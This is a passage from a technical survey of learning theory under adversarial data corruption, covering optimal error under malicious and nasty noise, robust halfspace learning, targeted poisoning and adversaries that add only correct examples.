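This learner succeeds because it treats a contradiction as a sign of tampering, which many algorithms don't do. For instance, the examples (x, +1) and (x, −1) cancel in an algorithm that uses only averages of g(x)·y, for functions g of its choice and labels y = ±1. Blanc and colleagues showed that algorithms which ignore contradictory pairs can tolerate nearly half as much nasty noise as malicious noise, because a malicious adversary needs two examples to imitate one nasty replacement, one to cancel the original and one to insert the substitute. The factor of two is also necessary if one-way functions exist. The class in the larger separation is artificial,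 and Blanc and colleagues leave open whether any natural class has a similar gap.

### What randomized classifiers gain

In the example with inputs a and b, a classifier that tosses a coin whenever it sees b has only half the error, whichever function is the target. In 1999 Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that under malicious noise no classifier can do better than half of Kearns and Li's limit. With a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension d, however, they could reach only 6/7 of it. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, closed this gap and found the optimal errors for the other models too:

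| Noise | Best error, fixed labels | Best error, randomized labels | Both at η = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | η/(1 − η) | η/(2(1 − η)) | 11.1% and 5.6% |
| Nasty, any distribution | 2η | 3η/2 | 20% and 15% |
| Nasty, one known distribution | 2η | η | 20% and 10% |
| Nasty, but only labels change | 2η | η | 20% and 10% |

For malicious noise, the learner looks for a randomized classifier h such that, for every c in H, the number of examples that c gets right and h gets wrong is on average at most half the number that c gets wrong. The target classifier errs only on corrupted examples, which make up at most a fraction η of the sample. Taking c to be the target therefore shows that the clean examples h gets wrong make up, on average, at most η/2 of the sample, or η/(2(1 − η)) of the clean examples.

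By the min-max theorem, such an h exists if, for every probability distribution over H, some classifier meets the condition on average. This can be checked one example at a time. Suppose a function c drawn from the distribution outputs 1 at x with probability 3/4, and h outputs 1 with probability 5/6. If the training label is 1, the chance that c is right and h is wrong is 3/4 × 1/6 = 1/8, exactly half the chance that c is wrong. If the label is 0, it is 1/4 × 5/6 ≈ 0.21, less than half the 3/4 chance that c is wrong. Mixtures of majority votes among at most seven functions in H can meet the condition whatever the probability that c outputs 1. To come within ε of the optimum, the algorithm needs about d/ε² examples and 1/ε ERM calls.

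An example shows why nasty noise leads to an error of 3η/2 when the learner doesn't know the distribution. Let an input b have probability η and a label that the learner cannot guess, and let another input z have probability η and label 1. The remaining probability is spread over a huge number of inputs with label 0. The adversary replaces every copy of z with a copy of b that has the wrong label. The learner now sees b equally often with each label and can only guess at random, which adds η/2 to its expected error. It also gets z wrong, which adds another η, because it never sees z and labels unfamiliar inputs 0. Labeling them 1 would get z right but get far more inputs wrong. A learner that knew the distribution would notice that z was missing.

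If no single input has high probability, one can toss a randomized classifier's coin for each input in advance and get a classifier with fixed labels and about the same error. Blanc also showed that the optimal classifier cannot always be a mixture of functions in H, and that no single learner is optimal for both malicious noise and pure label noise. The algorithm for nasty noise with a known distribution is not efficient, even if ERM is efficient.

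### Halfspaces

Kearns and Li gave a general way to make an efficient learner tolerate some malicious noise. If a learner needs m examples and the noise rate is about (log m)/m, a sample of that size is entirely clean with probability at least an inverse power of m. So one can train on many samples and keep the classifier that does best on further data. For halfspaces in n dimensions with target error ε, this method tolerates a noise rate of about ε/n, up to a logarithmic factor. Servedio's smooth boosting (2003), which limits the weight that boosting can put on any one example, tolerates a rate of order εγ if the data have a margin γ, meaning that the inputs have length at most 1 and none lies within γ of the boundary. The equivalence theorem of Blanc and colleagues extends both methods to nasty noise.

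Tolerating higher rates of corruption has required assumptions about the inputs. Suppose they are uniform on the unit sphere in n dimensions, the boundary passes through the origin, and the labels are ±1. The average of yx over clean examples then points in the direction of the true weight vector w, so a simple learner can use this average to estimate w's direction. But the average has length only about 0.8/√n, or 0.008 when n = 10,000, because most inputs are nearly perpendicular to w. An adversary who replaces 1% of the examples with copies of one unit vector perpendicular to w shifts the average by 0.01, which turns the learned direction by about 52 degrees and gives an error of 29%.

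The corrupted examples stand out as a group because they all lie far out in the same direction. An algorithm that Klivans, Long and Servedio published in 2009 uses this to remove them. It repeatedly finds the direction in which the inputs spread most and removes the inputs farthest out in that direction, stopping when the largest spread is small enough. The mean square of the remaining inputs in every direction is then at most 1/n times a logarithmic factor. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a share η of corrupted examples can therefore shift the average by at most about √(η/n), up to logarithmic factors. This is about √η relative to the length of the average, so the relative shift depends on the dimension n at most logarithmically. The algorithm tolerates a noise rate of order ε²/log(n/ε).

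Awasthi, Balcan and Long raised the tolerable corruption rate η to a constant times ε in 2014, which Kearns and Li's limit suggests is about the best possible. Their algorithm starts with a rough halfspace and then uses only the examples in a thin band around its boundary, where most of the remaining errors are. If the band contains a share β of the clean data, at most about η/β of the examples there are corrupted. As long as β is several times η, removing outliers and minimizing a convex loss can correct a constant fraction of the errors. The algorithm then moves to a thinner band. This works for all isotropic log-concave distributions, which include Gaussians and uniform distributions on convex bodies, rescaled to have equal spread in every direction.

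| Work | Inputs | Noise | Tolerable rate for error ε, up to constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns and Li | Any distribution | Malicious | (ε/n) log(n/ε) |
| Servedio | Any distribution with margin γ | Malicious | εγ |
| Klivans, Long and Servedio | Uniform on the sphere | Malicious | ε²/log(n/ε) |
| Klivans, Long and Servedio | Isotropic log-concave | Malicious | ε³/log²(n/ε) |
| Awasthi, Balcan and Long | Isotropic log-concave | Malicious | ε |
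| Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart | Gaussian | Nasty | ε |

In 2018 Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart reached the same order under nasty noise for Gaussian inputs. They also handled fixed-degree polynomial threshold functions and intersections of halfspaces, with weaker guarantees. In 2025 Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues extended outlier removal to every class that low-degree polynomials approximate well, under distributions with light enough tails. Shen has shown that the tolerable malicious noise rate can be a constant independent of ε if the data have a large margin and come from a mixture of log-concave distributions. This is compatible with Kearns and Li's limit because their proof puts a large probability on a single input.

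### Poisoning aimed at one test input

The adversary may care about only one test input, such as a particular person's loan application, and choose its corruptions to make the classifier misclassify it. An adversary that can replace a share η of the training data can do more damage by targeting one input this way than with untargeted nasty noise.

Suppose H shatters d inputs, where d − 1 of them have probability slightly below η each and the last one has the remaining probability. Whichever rare input the learner is tested on, the adversary can replace all copies of it in the training data. The learner then has to guess the label, so its average error is about (d − 1)η/2. With d = 11 and η = 1%, this is 5%, compared with at most 2% for untargeted noise.

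A majority vote can keep the error to order dη. The learner splits the training data into 4ηm blocks and trains a classifier on each. The adversary can corrupt at most ηm blocks, a quarter of them, so the vote can fail on a test input only if at least another quarter of the classifiers would have been wrong there without any corruption. Each block has 1/(4η) examples, so an optimal learner trained on a clean block has average error of order dη, and at most four times this share of test inputs can be vulnerable. With a million examples, of which the adversary may replace 100, there would be 400 blocks of 2,500. Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues established in 2022 that the optimal rate is dη, up to constants.

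They also showed that when H contains no perfect classifier, a small amount of poisoning can drive the error of every deterministic learner close to 1. Suppose there is a single input whose label is a fair coin toss. Among m labels, the majority typically leads by only about √m, so the adversary can change a small fraction of them to make the majority disagree with the test label. The error is then near 1, although random guessing would give 1/2. A learner can protect itself by comparing the average label with a random threshold between 1/2 − w and 1/2 + w. The adversary can move the average by only η, so it succeeds with probability about η/w, even if it knows the threshold. The random threshold may reduce accuracy by up to 2w, and choosing w = √η balances these two sources of error.

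Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, proved that the optimal excess over the best error in H is, in general, √(dη) up to logarithmic factors, and that randomized learners can achieve it even if the adversary sees all their random bits.

### Adversaries who add only correct examples

An adversary can carry out a targeted attack using only correctly labelled examples. In 2021 Blum, Hanneke and colleagues showed that, unless the classifier may abstain, halfspaces without a margin become unlearnable if the adversary sees the test input and may add any number of such examples.

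*Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty, 2026) studies a milder adversary that does not know the test input. It sees m clean examples, adds as many correctly labeled inputs as it likes, and shuffles the combined set. Developers do something similar when they inspect a data set and add more examples of rare cases.

An ERM keeps its usual guarantee, an error of at most about (d/m) log(m/d), because any function that fits the whole sample also fits the clean part. But the learners that reach the optimal rate d/m on clean data no longer reach it. Many of them, including bagging, take a majority vote of ERMs trained on different parts of the sample, which helps on clean data because the voters tend to err in different places. In the construction by Larsen and colleagues, the target is 0 everywhere, and there are about m/log(m/d) equally likely ordinary inputs,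 so with constant probability the sample misses at least d of them. There is also one extra input for each set T of d ordinary inputs. The adversary picks a set T that the sample has missed and adds a few copies of the extra input for T. When its training data contains that input, the ERM in this example outputs a function that is 1 exactly on T, which fits the data because T is unseen. Most parts of the sample contain a copy, so most voters make the same errors, and the vote has error of order (d/m) log(m/d).

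The ERM in this example is contrived, but a similar construction works if the ERM picks a random function that fits. If the parts are a constant fraction of the sample, a constant number of added examples is enough. The one-inclusion graph learner, from which Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro derived their graph-based robust learner, can do much worse. With m additions, its error can be 1/4 for a class of VC dimension 1. Its guarantee on clean data relies on the test input being equally likely to be any of the m + 1 inputs, and the additions break this symmetry. If the adversary must choose the additions without seeing the sample, the learner's error is again at most d/(m + 1).

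Larsen and colleagues left open whether some other learner could avoid the logarithmic factor. Mehrotra proved in August 2026 that none can in general for d ≥ 2, as Johny (2026), in *When Does More Correct Data Hurt?*, reports. One hard class comes from finite projective planes, in which every line has q + 1 points and every point lies on q + 1 lines. An input is a pair (r, M) of a point r and a line M through it. There are two kinds of target:

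- A line target L gives label 1 to the pairs whose line is L. The data are the q + 1 pairs (r, L), all with label 1.
- A point target p gives label 1 to the pairs whose line passes through p but whose point is not p. The data are the q + 1 pairs (p, M), all with label 0.

If q + 1 is about m/log m, the sample probably misses some pair (p, L). Whether the target is L or p, the adversary adds examples until the sample contains all the other pairs with line L, labelled 1, and all the other pairs with point p, labelled 0, each equally often. These labels are correct for both targets, so the learner can't tell which is the true one. The two targets disagree on (p, L), which has probability 1/(q + 1), or about (log m)/m.

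The factor log(m/d) is a modest loss. It is about 11.5 for d = 10 and a million clean examples, and many classes avoid it. Johny showed that added examples do no harm if they can only shrink the set of inputs on which the learner errs. For example, a learner of axis-parallel rectangles can output the smallest rectangle that contains all the positive examples. This rectangle always lies inside the true one, and further correct examples can only enlarge it. The same idea works for every class closed under intersection, such as intervals and conjunctions, and gives an average error below (21d + 34)/m however many examples the adversary adds. The VC dimension alone does not determine whether a class incurs the loss, since the projective-plane class does and the intervals do not, though both have d = 2. Whether halfspaces incur it is an open question.

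### A learnable problem that becomes unlearnable

In classification, a finite VC dimension keeps the error at order η even under nasty noise. Corruption can do more damage when the task is to estimate a probability distribution, where the learner knows a class of distributions, receives random draws from one of them and must output a distribution close to it. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) gives a class that is learnable from clean samples but not if an adversary may look at the sample and add a share η of further points. No learner for this class can then guarantee an error close to αη, for any constant α.

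Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2023 that every learnable class remains learnable when an adversary must choose the distribution of the added points in advance. An adversary who sees the sample first can defeat some of these classes, because adding points can then have the same effect as deleting them. Suppose that samples from a distribution p and from a randomly chosen distribution q, far from p, differ only in a few points. An adversary who can delete points could hide the difference by removing those points from a sample of q. Lechner and colleagues showed that an adversary who can only add points can hide it too, by inserting such points into samples of p.

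In classification with a finite number of bits per input, Blanc and Valiant's subsampling method removes the advantage an adversary gets from seeing the sample. The method needs a sample that grows with the logarithm of the number of possible inputs. Lechner and colleagues' class, which they describe as somewhat contrived, has infinitely many possible inputs, so the method does not apply to it.
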